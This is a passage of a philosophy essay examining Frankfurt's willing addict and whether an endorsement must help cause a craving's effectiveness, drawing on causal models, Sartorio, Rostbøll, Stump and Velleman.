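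Wright uses a more generous standard for reasons, by which information contributed to a decision if the person considered it and it counted in favour of the decision. Puppe doubts that causal laws govern decisions, but reaches a similar result by holding that we cause a person's decision when we give her a reason she accepts, even if she has other reasons. By this standard, the addict's endorsement would only have to count in favour of taking the drug when he took it, rather than supply a particular number of units. This works well for someone who thinks before deciding to take the drug, but less clearly for someone moved by an irresistible craving, since he may not have weighed anything.

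### What "enough" can mean

An endorsement needs a desire to favour, but that does not by itself rule out overdetermination. Wright and Puppe point out that nothing is ever sufficient on its own. When we call a match sufficient to start a fire, we mean that it is sufficient given other conditions that actually held, such as the presence of oxygen.

For the addict, the other conditions must include some desire for the drug that does not depend on his addiction. Suppose a poet has a mild desire for opium and badly wants to be the sort of poet who is moved by opium. He might dwell on the desire until it outweighs his wish to sleep. If he later becomes addicted and goes on strengthening his desire in the same way, his addiction and his endorsement may each be a sufficient cause. But if a man's only desire for opium comes from his addiction, then without the addiction his endorsement would have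 nothing to strengthen, and an attempt to create a new desire could take weeks and might fail.

The poet's endorsement must also work through his desire for opium. If he took opium only to live up to his image, without craving it, his endorsement would be enough to make him take the drug, but not to make the craving effective. In Frankfurt's terms, his will would be a different first-order desire, such as the desire to do what decadent poets do.

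How an endorsement strengthens a craving matters too. In the example with 11 units, the two contributions add. Suppose instead that endorsing a craving doubles it. The addict's craving then rises from 12 to 24, so his endorsement contributes as much as his addiction does. But if he had only a mild taste of strength 2 instead of an addiction, doubling it would give 4, which is too little to move him. His endorsement is neither needed nor enough to move him, despite its large contribution.

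The outcomes in this case, and in the case where the endorsement adds 5 units, are the same as for an inert endorsement, because the craving is effective exactly when the man is addicted. An experimenter who could only switch the addiction on and off would miss both contributions. To detect them, she would have to weaken the addiction gradually until the craving was effective only with the endorsement.

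Weakening the addiction would not distinguish overdetermination from standby so easily, since a standby endorsement would begin to contribute as the craving weakened. Measuring the craving at full strength would distinguish them. With an endorsement of 11 units, the measurement would be 23 if the endorsement was already contributing and 12 if it was only on standby.

Halpern and the computer scientist Hana Chockler developed a way to quantify each cause's share. A cause's degree of responsibility is 1/(N + 1), where N is the smallest number of other changes needed to make the effect depend on it. For the overdetermined addict, one change is needed, the removal of his addiction, so his endorsement scores 1/2. It would score 0 if it were on standby. Frankfurt thought that two people who each flick a sufficient switch may both be *fully* responsible. The views need not conflict, because Chockler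 and Halpern's number measures how close the effect comes to depending on a cause, not how much blame anyone deserves.

### The dormant addiction

The man who takes a drug for its effects, unaware that he is addicted to it, comes from Frankfurt's later essay "What We Are Morally Responsible For". Frankfurt called this a dormant addiction, and Greenspan describes it as a "backup factor".

Let A be 1 if the man is addicted, D be 1 if he wants the drug for its effects, and B be 1 if his addiction drives him to take it. Then B = A and not D, and he takes the drug if D or B is 1. This is the standby structure, with the addiction as the backup that drives him only if he doesn't want the drug for its effects. By both Halpern–Pearl definitions, his desire for the drug's effects is a cause of his taking it, and his addiction is neither a cause nor part of one.

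The dormant case is easier for Frankfurt than the willing addict's because the man acts entirely on a desire that the addiction did not produce. It is close to the 1969 case of Jones and Black, with an addiction in place of Black. It does not support the verdict on the willing addict, whose addiction is active and drives the craving that moves him. If his endorsement is only a backup cause, it has the same role as the addiction in the dormant case. A theory that discounts the dormant addiction because it does no causal work should discount such an endorsement for the same reason.

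The two men would be hard to tell apart by what they would do in other circumstances. Each takes the drug, and each would still take it if he lacked only his addiction, or only the desire or endorsement that accompanies it. If one acts freely and the other does not, the difference must lie in what actually moved them.

### Sartorio on freedom and actual causes

In *Causation and Free Will* (2016), Carolina Sartorio develops this thought into a general theory, arguing that freedom is "exclusively a function of the relevant actual causal sequences" (quoted in Cyr, *Review of Carolina Sartorio's Causation and Free Will*). Part of the appeal, as Sartorio explains in an interview with Marshall (*An Actual Sequence View of Freedom*), is that coercion, manipulation and brainwashing all seem to threaten freedom through the way they bring actions about.

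Whittle (2018), in *Causation and the Grounds of Freedom*, identifies a supervenience claim at the core of Sartorio's theory. Roughly, two people cannot differ in how freely they act unless the parts of the actual sequence that ground their freedom also differ. Sartorio takes those parts to be causes.

If a willing addict's endorsement is only on standby, his addiction makes his craving effective and the endorsement contributes nothing. The unwilling addict's addiction also makes his craving effective, despite his resistance. If nothing else in their causal histories differs, Sartorio's theory implies that the two men are equally free, and Frankfurt's contrast between them disappears. The contrast can survive if the endorsement is a second cause, so that the craving's effectiveness is overdetermined. Someone who accepts Sartorio's theory therefore has a strong reason to care whether the endorsement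 is a second cause or only on standby.

The two histories may differ in other ways. Sartorio thinks that when people act freely, the causes of their action include both their reasons for doing it and the absence of reasons to do otherwise. A defender of Frankfurt could therefore say that the willing addict takes the drug partly because he has no wish to refrain. But the unwilling addict has that wish and takes the drug anyway, because his craving is stronger. It is hard to see, then, how the absence of the wish could help explain why the willing addict takes the drug.

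An active endorsement might not be enough for Sartorio either. On her theory, acting freely involves being sensitive to reasons, and an addict with an irresistible craving may not be. Whittle doubts that Sartorio's account of this sensitivity is consistent with Frankfurt-style cases such as Jones and Black, which are supposed to motivate the focus on actual sequences.

Sartorio's theory also bears on people who bring about their own addictions. Suppose a man wanted to be moved by a craving for heroin, and deliberately took it until he was addicted. His endorsement caused the addiction, and the addiction now makes his craving effective. If causation were transitive, meaning that a cause of a cause is always a cause of the effect, his earlier endorsement would be a cause of his taking heroin tonight. But Sartorio denies that causation is transitive, as a review of *Causation and Free Will*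 in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews notes. His endorsement might still be a cause of what he does tonight, but showing this would require a separate argument.

The same review describes an alternative view, on which an action's freedom depends on its causal history and on some actual facts that are not among its causes. It suggests this may be how John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza understand their own theory, which requires the agent to own the mechanism that produces the action. Someone who took this view could accept that the willing addict's endorsement did nothing to produce his action and still hold that it matters to whether he acts freely. They would have to explain why it matters.

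## Frankfurt's later essays, 1975 to 2004: deciding, guiding and being satisfied

Frankfurt's later essays offer several explanations of how an endorsement could matter without producing anything. He came to them through an objection about authority that Gary Watson raised in 1975, when he asked why a person could not be a wanton about his second-order desires too. The willing addict finds a craving in himself, and he might just as passively find that he approves of it. In *Freedom as Satisfaction?*, Rostbøll (2004) connects this with a second objection. If a second-order desire needs the backing of a third-order one, the third will need a fourth, and there is no obvious place to stop.

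Neither objection is about what an endorsement causes. But each time Frankfurt tried to answer them, he changed his account of what an endorsement is, which affected what it could cause.

### Being active, 1975 and 1976

In "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975), Frankfurt held that nobody can be a passive bystander to his own second-order volitions. He also held that a person is active with respect to a desire if he identifies with it, and active with respect to what he does if it results from that identification.

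The addict can meet one of these two conditions without the other if his endorsement has no causal effect. He identifies with his craving, so he is active with respect to it. But his addiction alone makes him take the drug, so he doesn't take it as a result of identifying with anything. He would be active in wanting the drug but passive in taking it. This is odd but not impossible, since a football fan can fully endorse her team's tactics and still only watch the match.

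This reading depends heavily on the word "outcome". Frankfurt may have meant only that the action comes from a desire with which the person identifies. But as Rostbøll notes, the 1975 essay also repeats the distinction between doing something unavoidable and doing it only because it is unavoidable. That distinction concerns what moves people, so Frankfurt probably still thought in 1975 that the willing addict's endorsement helps to move him.

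In "Identification and Externality" (1976), Frankfurt asked what makes a desire a person's own. A spasm in someone's arm happens to him, while raising the arm is something he does, and Frankfurt thought that desires and feelings divide in a similar way. He denied that approving of a desire makes it a person's own, because approval also goes on in a person's mind and may merely happen in him, as a spasm does. An approval that merely happens in him cannot make anything else his own. If he needs to approve of that approval to make it his, the same problem arises for the second approval, and a regress begins.

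This also shows that an endorsement can do causal work without making a desire someone's own. Suppose a hypnotist makes an addict delight in his craving, and this delight strengthens the craving. The craving then moves him partly because he wants it to, as Frankfurt said of the willing addict in 1971. But if the delight is not really his, it is hard to see how it could make the craving his.

Frankfurt suggested that decisions might succeed where approval fails, because a decision does not seem to be something that could merely happen in a person. He compared two conflicts. A man who wants to go to a concert and to see a film will settle for the film if the concert is sold out. Another man wants to compliment an acquaintance on a success but also feels a jealous urge to hurt him. If he misses the chance to compliment him, he will not hurt him as a second choice. However strong the jealous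 urge is, it has no place in his ranking of what to do.

### The driver coasting downhill, 1978

In "The Problem of Action" (1978), Frankfurt wrote about bodily movements rather than desires, and asked what makes some movements actions. The leading answer was Donald Davidson's causal theory. Di Nucci explains in *Action, Deviance, and Guidance* that Davidson thought someone flips a switch intentionally only if a suitable attitude and belief cause her to do it. For example, she might want to light the room and believe that flipping the switch will light it.

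The lecture slides *Frankfurt's Further Objections to Causal Theories of Action* set out three of Frankfurt's complaints about causal theories of action. One is that if actions differ from other movements only in their causes, a person could not tell that she was acting just from being aware of what was happening at the time, because she would have to know how the movement came about. The slides question this, because an intention may go on having effects while a person acts. A woman swimming the Channel keeps swimming because she still intends to reach the other side, and she would climb into the boat if she dropped the intention. Another complaint is that theories that describe only earlier causes allow a person to lose all connection with her movements as soon as they begin. A theory that gives intentions a continuing role would seem to avoid this complaint too.

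The remaining complaint, which is harder to answer, is that whatever causes a theory specifies, they could produce a movement that is plainly not an action. In Davidson's own example, a climber wants to be rid of the man hanging on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused the movement, but he did not let go intentionally.

Frankfurt's 1971 claim about the willing addict has the same weakness. Suppose an addict is so thrilled by his craving that his heart races, and this agitation sharpens the craving. His wanting to be moved by the craving has made it stronger, but only by accident. If an endorsement must help make the craving effective, it presumably has to do so in the right way, and Frankfurt did not say what that is.

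As an alternative to the causal theory, Frankfurt proposed that a movement is an action if it is under the person's guidance while it happens. He called behaviour purposive if something stands ready to correct its course when other forces interfere, though that need not be the person. Carter gives Frankfurt's example of pupils that widen as the light fades. The widening is purposive, but the person does not guide it.

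Guidance does not require the person to do anything either. A driver coasting downhill may be satisfied with the car's speed and direction and never touch the controls. Gravity moves the car, but Frankfurt held that its movement is still under the driver's guidance, because he "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and could have done so fairly effectively. Frankfurt accepted that actions have causes but denied that a particular kind of causal history is what makes them actions.

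### Is the willing addict like the driver?

In 1978 Frankfurt was concerned with the guidance of bodily movements, and all three addicts guide their hands when they take the drug. To distinguish the willing addict from the others, we would have to extend the account and say that he also guides which desire moves him. We could then compare the craving to gravity and the endorsement to the driver, though Frankfurt did not make this comparison himself. A standby endorsement would be enough to put the addict in charge of his will, even though the addiction supplies all the force.

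A more serious problem with the comparison is that the driver has brakes. He leaves the brake pedal alone because he is content with his speed, and this is partly why the car keeps its speed. If he had been unhappy, he would have slowed down. His contentment therefore makes a difference to how fast the car goes, though some philosophers deny that leaving a pedal alone can be a cause. The willing addict's contentment makes no such difference, because his craving would move him even if he were unhappy with it, as it moves the unwilling addict.

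A closer comparison would be a car with an accelerator, no brakes and locked steering. The driver likes where it is going and would press the accelerator if it slowed down. He may be guiding the car by the letter of Frankfurt's definition, which requires corrections that keep the behaviour on course but not the power to stop it. But it would be just as natural to call him a passenger who can press the accelerator. The standby addict has the same limited guidance over his will, because he can help to keep it as it is but cannot change it.

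Frankfurt required the driver to be in a position to intervene. An addict whose endorsement is inert does not meet even this condition, because he has no way to revive a fading craving. The standby addict does have a way, even if he never needs to use it. Di Nucci suggests that we might understand this sort of ability as a disposition, which a person can have without ever exercising it. Philosophers have since built several theories on Frankfurt's idea, and *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) finds the existing versions problematic.

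When the addict's craving fades after a dose, his addiction will bring it back, much as his pupils will widen when the light dims. His endorsement is also disposed to restore the craving. To count only the endorsement as the man's own guidance, we must already know that it represents his point of view and the addiction does not. Frankfurt thought that a spider guides its own legs as it walks, so he did not think that guidance requires a capacity for reflection. Guidance therefore cannot replace identification, though identification might require it.

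### Di Nucci's charge of inconsistency

Di Nucci argues in *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt* that the guidance account undermines the 1969 example of Jones and Black. Suppose Black wants Jones to kill a man named Smith. Frankfurt's claim that Jones could not have avoided killing Smith depends on Jones killing him whether or not Black intervenes. But if Black had intervened, he would have controlled Jones's brain and nerves. Jones could not have corrected or stopped his movements, so they would not have been under his guidance. By Frankfurt's 1978 account, they would not have been Jones's actions, and blaming him would be like blaming a policeman's baton, because Black would have killed Smith by using Jones's body.

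If Black had stepped in, Jones would have been about to do something else, and he would not have killed Smith. Di Nucci concludes that Jones would have avoided killing Smith. If so, Jones had an alternative, and the example does not show that people can be responsible without one.

The best reply is that Black could change Jones's decision and then withdraw, leaving Jones to guide the killing himself. Di Nucci answers that Jones would return to his original plan once he regained control, so Black would have to keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over. But in this version Black has made Jones decide to kill Smith, so Jones no longer has the original plan to return to.

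Di Nucci also objects that if Black merely kept watch after his first intervention, Jones would seem responsible there too. Frankfurt can accept this, because his argument requires Jones to kill Smith in both scenarios but not to be blameless in either. The reply is weaker if we ask about Jones's decision rather than the killing, because Jones may not make a decision that Black implants in him.

A different tension between the two essays matters more for the addict's case. In the 1969 essay, Black's readiness to intervene plays no part in what Jones does, but in the 1978 essay, the driver's readiness to intervene puts the car's movement under his guidance. Di Nucci notes that on the guidance view, Black seems to take part in what Jones does even if he never intervenes.

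The essays are consistent if one is about why something happens and the other is about who controls it. Black's readiness does not explain why Jones acted. The driver's readiness to press a pedal does not explain why the car rolls downhill either, though it does bear on who controls the car. Frankfurt's 1971 claim was about why the craving moves the addict, so the guidance account cannot support it. At most, that account offers a weaker claim instead, that the craving moves the addict while he stands ready to keep it going.

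### Deciding, 1987

Frankfurt returned to the regress in "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987), with an example from arithmetic. Someone does a calculation and checks the answer. She could keep checking forever, but at some point she adopts the answer without reservation because she believes that any further accurate check would confirm it. Stopping there is not arbitrary. Rostbøll explains that, for Frankfurt, a person can also stop forming desires of higher orders when he has no conflict or doubt. He decides in favour of a desire, and the decision makes it "fully his own".

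This role is constitutive, in the way that an owner's consent makes a visitor a guest without causing him to enter. Frankfurt wrote that a person has the desire he decides on "by his own will", which sounds like a claim about where the desire came from. But Rostbøll reports that Frankfurt also denied that people can causally create their own characters, and thought they can only take responsibility for the characteristics they have.

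A person can disown a desire by deciding against it, even if he still acts on it. According to course notes from MIT OpenCourseWare, a desire that someone rejects becomes an "outlaw" in the 1987 essay. Such a desire can still force the person to act, as the unwilling addict's craving does. By the same reasoning, the willing addict's decision can presumably make his craving his own without helping to move him to act.

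A person can arguably decide in favour of something that will happen anyway, by deciding how to regard it. A passenger on a train to Edinburgh cannot decide where it goes, but she can decide to stop regretting that she caught it and to treat Edinburgh as where she wants to be. The willing addict could similarly decide how to regard his craving, even if he cannot decide whether it moves him.

The comparison with arithmetic suggests that such a decision must have some effects. If a woman says she has adopted 42 as the answer but goes on writing 41 in her accounts, she has not adopted it. Likewise, a man who has really decided in favour of his craving would stop making appointments at the clinic, and would probably defend his habit to his friends. His decision could have all these effects on the rest of his life even if it added nothing to the craving. So the 1987 account may rule out an endorsement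 with no effects, but it does not require the endorsement to help make the desire effective.

The MIT notes point out that Frankfurt did not analyse what a decision is. Rostbøll adds, following the philosopher Michael Bratman, that people can make decisions they do not identify with. If they can, a decision needs something further to give it authority, and the regress returns.

### Being satisfied, 1992

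In "The Faintest Passion" (1992), Frankfurt tried to end the regress of endorsements without adding another act or attitude. He still thought that a person identifies with a desire by having a higher-order desire that endorses it, but he added that the person must be satisfied with this endorsement. He described satisfaction as "simply having no interest in making changes". Being satisfied does not involve approving of the endorsement or deciding to keep it, so there is no further attitude that needs endorsing.

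On Frankfurt's account, a wholehearted person is satisfied that certain elements of his psychology should be "among the causes and considerations" that determine what he thinks, feels and does. The willing addict is satisfied that his craving should be one of these causes. This does not imply that his satisfaction is also one of them, just as a shareholder's satisfaction that the chief executive runs the company does not imply that she helps to run it.

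Satisfaction is also poorly suited to be a second cause of the craving's effectiveness. An endorsing desire might push the addict towards the drug, but satisfaction can't, because it is the absence of any interest in change. It could matter in the way a driver's not braking matters, but only if the addict could stop himself from taking the drug. His endorsing desire might still help cause him to take it, though nothing in Frankfurt's 1992 account requires this.

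The account makes a different causal demand, about how satisfaction arises. Frankfurt added that a person's lack of interest in change "must derive from his understanding of and evaluation of" his own condition. A man too drugged to think about himself is not satisfied in this sense, even if he has no wish to change. But Frankfurt did not say that the satisfaction must itself cause anything.

### Rostbøll's objection

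Rostbøll doubts that satisfaction can meet both of Frankfurt's requirements. It must require the person to do nothing, so that it ends the regress, but it must also be reflective, so that it distinguishes him from a wanton. Rostbøll argues that if a person evaluates his condition, he takes a stance on it, and if he takes no stance, his contentment is just something that happens to him.

Frankfurt has a partial answer. Suppose one tenant has never read her lease, and another has read it carefully and found nothing she wants to change. Neither has decided to accept the terms, but only the second tenant's lack of complaint reflects what she knows about them. The satisfied person is like the second tenant, who still made some judgements as she read, so a critic can ask what makes those judgements her own. Frankfurt has probably shown how a satisfied person differs from a wanton, but it is less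 clear that he has stopped the regress.

Rostbøll objects more broadly that it matters how the satisfaction arose. An addict may believe he takes drugs only because he really wants to, when he has unconsciously adapted his second-order volition to a craving he cannot resist. Rostbøll compares this with the political theorist Jon Elster's account of sour grapes, in which people adjust their preferences to what they can get. Elster himself, however, explained addiction more by the nature of the drug.

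Rostbøll borrows five conditions from the philosopher Richard Double to distinguish such addicts from free ones. A person must know his own mind, be willing to examine his desires critically, be intelligent enough to see what follows from them, and have some power over his choices. The fifth condition is that the other four are all true of a single agent. Suppose an addict knows the drug will probably kill him early, cares more about living than about the drug, and still concludes that he endorses his addiction. Rostbøll finds it hard to see what would make that endorsement free.

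Rostbøll then uses Frankfurt's own 1969 distinction against him. Frankfurt asked whether a person acted only because he had no alternative, and we can also ask whether the addict is content only because he has no alternative. We cannot tell this from a perfect match between his craving and his wishes, since we would find the same match if he had accepted his addiction only because he could not escape it.

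This is a strong objection to the idea that satisfaction is enough for freedom, but it does not restore the requirement that the endorsement help make the craving effective. An addict might think clearly and honestly about his life, compare it with the alternatives and conclude that he likes it, though his approval adds nothing to his craving. If the objection is only about where satisfaction comes from, it does not apply to him, because his endorsement has good causes. He may also meet Double's condition about power over choices by having power over what he endorses, since Rostbøll does not think that Double requires an ability to do otherwise.

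Taylor, in *Identification and Quasi-Desires*, also rejects the satisfaction account because it relies on the person's own attitudes to his desires, and proposes an objective test instead. Such a test might detect an addict's self-deception, but it would need an explicit causal condition to determine whether his endorsement plays any causal role.

### Freedom as agreement, 2004

In his Tanner Lectures at Stanford University, *I. Taking Ourselves Seriously II. Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2004) almost completely dropped the demand that the endorsement do causal work. He held that a person's will is free when the desire that governs his action agrees with his higher-order volition about which desire should govern it. A person who is also wholehearted, with no conflict at any higher level, has "all the freedom for which finite creatures can reasonably hope".

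By this standard the willing addict's will is free. In 1971 Frankfurt had said that it was not, because the craving would have moved the addict whatever he wanted. Rostbøll, writing in the same year as the lectures, argues more generally that Frankfurt had moved from a conception of freedom that requires the power to have a different will to one that requires only satisfaction with the will one has.

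When Frankfurt compared free will with free action in 2004, he used "because" only in defining free action. He defined a free act as one that a person performs "simply because he wants to perform it". The matching definition of a free will would be a will that a person has because he wants to have it, which is close to what Frankfurt wrote in 1971. His 2004 definition requires only that the will be the one the person wants.

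Frankfurt was also explicit that the history of the agreement does not matter. Causes outside a person's control and indifferent to his wishes might produce it, and so might "equally blind chance". In 1971, however, he had written that someone whose will matches his wishes only by "happy chance" may feel that he lacks freedom. In the later text, he described the unity in which free will consists as "purely structural", and the structure he described contains agreement and the absence of conflict, with no mention of one desire making another effective. This counts against reconciling the two texts by saying that chance could produce a person whose endorsements then have a causal role.

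Frankfurt took a similar view of responsibility for one's character. Aristotle thought that people are responsible for their characters because they helped to cause them. Frankfurt replied that responsibility depends on whether a person takes responsibility for their character, not on whether they produced it. Once we accept desires, he wrote, "Their force is now our force", and so we are active when they move us. Weary resignation is enough for acceptance, which is usually so automatic that we do not notice it. Rejecting a desire takes more, because a person has to struggle conscientiously against it, though they do not have to win.

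The table compares these texts. Frankfurt did not explicitly discuss an inert endorsement in any of them, so all the verdicts are inferred.

| Text | What makes a desire one's own | What the endorsement must cause | Is an inert endorsement enough? |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Three Concepts of Free Action" (1975) | A second-order volition in its favour | The action, on the likeliest reading, if the person is to be active in doing it | Inferred: enough to own the craving, but not to be active in taking the drug |
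| "Identification and Externality" (1976) | Not approval alone, but perhaps a decision | Nothing specified | Inferred: not if it is mere approval; otherwise unclear |
| "The Problem of Action" (1978) | Not discussed, since the essay is about movements | Nothing now, but the person must be able to intervene | Inferred, by extending the account to desires: no |
| "Identification and Wholeheartedness" (1987) | A decision made without reservation | Nothing that makes the desire effective | Inferred: yes |
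| "The Faintest Passion" (1992) | An endorsing desire with which the person is satisfied | Nothing, though the satisfaction must come from self-evaluation | Inferred: yes |
| Tanner Lectures (2004) | Willing acceptance, which is usually automatic | Nothing | Inferred, though the text comes close to stating it: yes |

In the lectures, Frankfurt does give causal work a role, but in caring rather than in freedom. His example is a person who idly wants to flick away a crumb. She is willing to be moved by this desire, so she wills freely, but she would not mind if the desire vanished. A person who cares about something also wants to keep wanting it, and is disposed to renew the desire if it starts to fade.

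Frankfurt had described the willing addict in nearly the same words in 1971. By his 2004 standard, the addict's readiness to revive his craving shows that he cares about it. By the same standard, his will would be just as free if he lacked that readiness and merely went along with the craving, as the other person goes along with wanting to flick the crumb.

In writing about caring, Frankfurt also returned to something like guidance. He wrote that we guide the course of our desires by caring about things, and that if we cared about nothing we would have no active part in shaping what our wills become. An addict whose endorsement has no causal effect could be disposed to try to keep his craving alive, and to that extent care about it. But his attempts would fail, so his caring would not guide his will over time, even if he willed freely at each moment.

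## Stump, Velleman and Bratman: must the attitude that speaks for the agent also move him?

Philosophers sometimes say that an attitude "speaks for" a person when it represents where he stands, and is not just one more thing going on in his mind. Frankfurt needed the willing addict's endorsement to speak for him in this sense. Watson objected that second-order desires are still only desires, so adding them to a conflict just increases "the number of contenders". Frankfurt's later essays tried to answer this objection.

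Even if the willing addict's endorsement helps to move him, that does not explain why it speaks for him, so it does not answer Watson's question. The craving moves him too, and more powerfully. If moving a person were enough, the craving would also speak for the unwilling addict, who always gives in to it. Requiring that the endorsement strengthen the craving does not help either, since a delight that a hypnotist had implanted could do that without being the addict's own.

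Watson himself held that a person's standpoint consists of his values, roughly the ends and principles he would defend in a cool and honest moment. A free agent's actions come from these values, whereas a kleptomaniac's desire to steal operates independently of what he thinks worth doing. An irresistible craving also operates independently of its owner's values, even if he happens to value it, so there is some reason to doubt that the willing addict acts freely.

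But Watson also noticed that people value some activities only when an appetite prompts them. Someone who loves dining wants hunger to be what makes him eat, and would feel the loss if tasteless capsules nourished him and took his hunger away. Frankfurt could say the same about the addict. What the addict wants is for the craving to move him, and he gets this whether or not his endorsement adds anything. (The diner can usually put down his fork, though.)

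### Stump's conditions for a free will

Stump (1988), in *Sanctification, Hardening of the Heart, and Frankfurt's Concept of Free Will*, revised Frankfurt's theory in order to apply it to Christian theology, including the puzzle of how God could harden someone's heart without taking away his free will. She began with three conditions that she took Frankfurt to set for freedom of the will:

1. The person has second-order volitions.
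2. The first-order desires that move him do not conflict with those volitions.
3. His second-order volitions have produced, directly or indirectly, the first-order desires that move him, and if those volitions had been different, different desires would have moved him.

The third condition requires that the willing addict's endorsement help produce his will, and that a different endorsement would have produced a different will. If his endorsement overdetermines his will, it meets only the first requirement. An inert or standby endorsement meets neither. The addict's will is therefore unfree in every version, as Frankfurt said in 1971.

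Stump thanks Frankfurt and the philosopher William Alston for suggestions about these conditions, and credits Frankfurt with correcting misunderstandings of his own account. Frankfurt had therefore probably seen a causal condition on freedom of the will and did not object to it, though the thanks do not show that he agreed with it.

Frankfurt himself used similar language in "On the Necessity of Ideals", which discusses people who cannot bring themselves to do something. Velleman (2020), in *Self to Self*, explains that Frankfurt wanted to distinguish this kind of inability from a compulsion. Frankfurt thought that if a motive constrains someone partly because he endorses it, then "the constraint is itself imposed by his will". This is close to what he had written about the willing addict, so he had not entirely given up the causal idea, even though his accounts of decision and satisfaction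 did not require it.

Stump attached her causal condition to freedom of the will, which the willing addict lacks anyway. Her condition for acting freely was weaker. Frankfurt had required the will that moves a person to be his "because it was the will he wanted", but in Stump's summary it need only be "his own will". One of her examples requires even less. A university teacher wants to leave a room to teach his class, but a black cat is asleep above the door, and after a struggle he gives in to his superstitious fear and stays. Stump counts him as acting freely, although he does not have the will he wants.

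If she is right, acting freely does not require a person's will to agree with his endorsement, let alone result from it. A willing addict could then act freely even if his endorsement is inert, standby or overdetermining. But the unwilling addict might act freely too, unless his craving is a more serious obstacle than the teacher's fear.

Stump's conditions are also in tension with her general description of freedom as the absence of obstacles to what one wants. Nothing stops the willing addict from having the will he wants, so his will looks free by that description. To keep the third condition, she would have to count his craving as an obstacle even though it obstructs nothing he wants, as a locked door might be an obstacle even to someone who is happy to stay inside.

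In *Agency and Inner Freedom*, Garnett argues that philosophers have wrongly assumed that whatever constrains a person must be external to her. If an alcoholic's urge to drink is foreign to her, something external constrains her, and we still have not explained how her own desires could constrain her. Garnett concludes that asking which desires are truly a person's own does not help explain how parts of herself can make her unfree. The willing addict illustrates this, since Frankfurt held that the craving is the addict's own but that his will is not free. Answering Watson's question would therefore not settle whether the addict is free.

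### Stump's successful volitions

Stump noticed that Frankfurt's term "second-order volition" covers both an unwilling addict who gives in to his craving and a reformed addict who has stopped. Both want the desire to refrain to be their will, but only the reformed addict succeeds. Stump therefore reserved the term for a second-order desire that moves a person to make the corresponding first-order desire his will. In her usage, the unwilling addict has a second-order desire but no second-order volition.

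The willing addict has a volition in this sense only if his endorsement helps to make the craving his will. An overdetermining endorsement would qualify, but an inert or standby one would not. Whether he has a second-order volition is therefore a causal question, which he could not settle just by considering what he wants. The new definition does not help to answer it. Similarly, a lawyer has persuaded a jury only if her speech convinced them, but we can know what "persuade" means without knowing whether they had made up their minds before she spoke.

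Frankfurt's best reply is that he needed a word for the preference itself, whether or not it succeeds. Wantons are people without second-order volitions, so Stump's usage would count the unwilling addict as a wanton, along with a willing addict whose endorsement has no effect, though both care a great deal about what moves them. Stump's revised conditions avoid part of this problem by initially requiring only second-order desires. But she then has to explain why the unwilling addict's failed preference represents him without appealing to its effectiveness.

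On Stump's account, second-order desires express a person's reasoning, and a person is identified with her intellect because she would no longer be a person without it. The reasoning can be hasty, invalid or unconscious, so even an addict with poor judgement could have an endorsement that speaks for him. This answer to Watson does not depend on how much causal power the endorsement has.

Stump wrote that the intellect's approval is at least part of what makes a desire effective. She followed Thomas Aquinas in holding that people will an action only if their intellect presents it, under some description, as good. Aquinas thought that the intellect moves the will by showing it an end rather than by pushing it. If Aquinas is right, a craving could not make anyone willingly take a drug unless he saw something good in taking it at that moment. An irresistible craving would therefore have to affect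 his judgement too, and Frankfurt's picture of a craving that moves the addict whatever he thinks would need some qualification.

One of Stump's examples, however, suggests that a person can identify with a desire too late for the identification to have caused her action. Stump adapts the biblical story of Tamar and imagines that she has a son who looks just like the man who raped her. Tamar loves the boy, but one day her revulsion overcomes her and she hits him. Afterwards she might think that she lost control of herself, or she might conclude that she hates him. Stump holds that in the second case Tamar identifies with her revulsion by forming a second-order volition in its favour.

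That volition cannot have caused the blow, though it may well affect how Tamar treats her son from then on. On Stump's definition, only those later effects could make it a volition. If Tamar can still identify with the desire that made her hit him, the attitude that speaks for her did not move her at the time.

### Velleman's search for the agent's part

J. David Velleman argued in his 1992 essay "What Happens When Someone Acts?" that something in a person's mind must do the causal work that we credit to the person. *Velleman's self-referential theory of action* (Speaks 2004) sets out the argument. Velleman thought that Davidson's standard causal theory leaves out the agent's own part. An addict may go to his dealer because he wants heroin and believes the dealer has some, and yet seem a bystander to his own behaviour. Someone who offends a friend out of an unconscious wish may seem equally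 uninvolved.

Velleman did not want to add the agent as a special kind of cause, in addition to the states and events in his mind. He therefore looked for a mental state that does what we think the agent does, which is to review his motives and put weight behind some of them. His account is functional in the sense that the state stands in for the agent because of what it does.

Velleman argued that this state must be one whose influence the person cannot review. If he could review it, he could reject it, and we would have to ask again what makes it speak for him. The agent also directs every such review, so whatever plays the agent's role must already be operating during the review. Neither second-order desires nor Watson's values qualify, because a person can feel alienated from either.

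Velleman's candidate was the desire to act in accordance with reasons. He thought reasons were considerations that make an action intelligible to the person doing it, so this is also a desire to do what makes sense to oneself. Someone who wanted to get rid of this desire would presumably look for a good reason to do so, and would then be acting on that same desire. Clark, in *Inescapability and the Analysis of Agency*, describes a later version in which the motive is self-understanding, and anyone who can act for reasons must have it.

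In the willing addict's case, the desire to do what makes sense would have to add its force to the craving because taking the drug makes sense to him. His endorsement would contribute only indirectly. He thinks of himself as a man who takes the drug and likes being moved to take it, and this helps make sense of his taking it tonight. In the unwilling addict, the same desire presumably opposes the craving but is weaker.

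In *Self to Self*, Velleman tells a story about how a person's view of himself might affect a craving. A colleague always found the next cigarette worth smoking, since he could quit after it just as well as before. He stopped by not thinking of himself as a smoker. Velleman suggests that the colleague was pretending to be a non-smoker and got carried away. Lighting a cigarette no longer fitted the story he was acting out, and motives that had seemed irresistible no longer controlled him. A willing addict might do the reverse, by adopting a story that his craving fits. But this is one anecdote and Velleman's interpretation of it, and the colleague's craving was not irresistible in Frankfurt's sense, since he did stop.

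An inert endorsement fails Velleman's test, because the craving would move the addict without help from his desire to do what makes sense. A standby endorsement fails too, at least as an account of his part in tonight's drug-taking. In *Self to Self*, Velleman describes a martial arts student who throws himself into a fight and trusts his self-restraint to stop him if he goes too far. That restraint belongs to the student, but he is acting on his aggression. The standby addict's endorsement is likewise a motive he has but is not acting on, and unlike the student's restraint, it could not stop him.

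Whether an overdetermining endorsement passes depends on what the agent has to do. The addict passes if his desire to do what makes sense only has to add force to his craving. He probably does not pass if he has to settle which motive he acts on, because he would have acted on the craving whatever force he added.

Speaks adds to this uncertainty by objecting that Velleman seems to switch between a desire to act for reasons and a desire to act for the *best* reasons. A person plausibly cannot lose the desire to act for reasons and still be an agent, but this desire does not help him choose between competing motives. A desire to act for the best reasons would help, but he could lose it and still be an agent.

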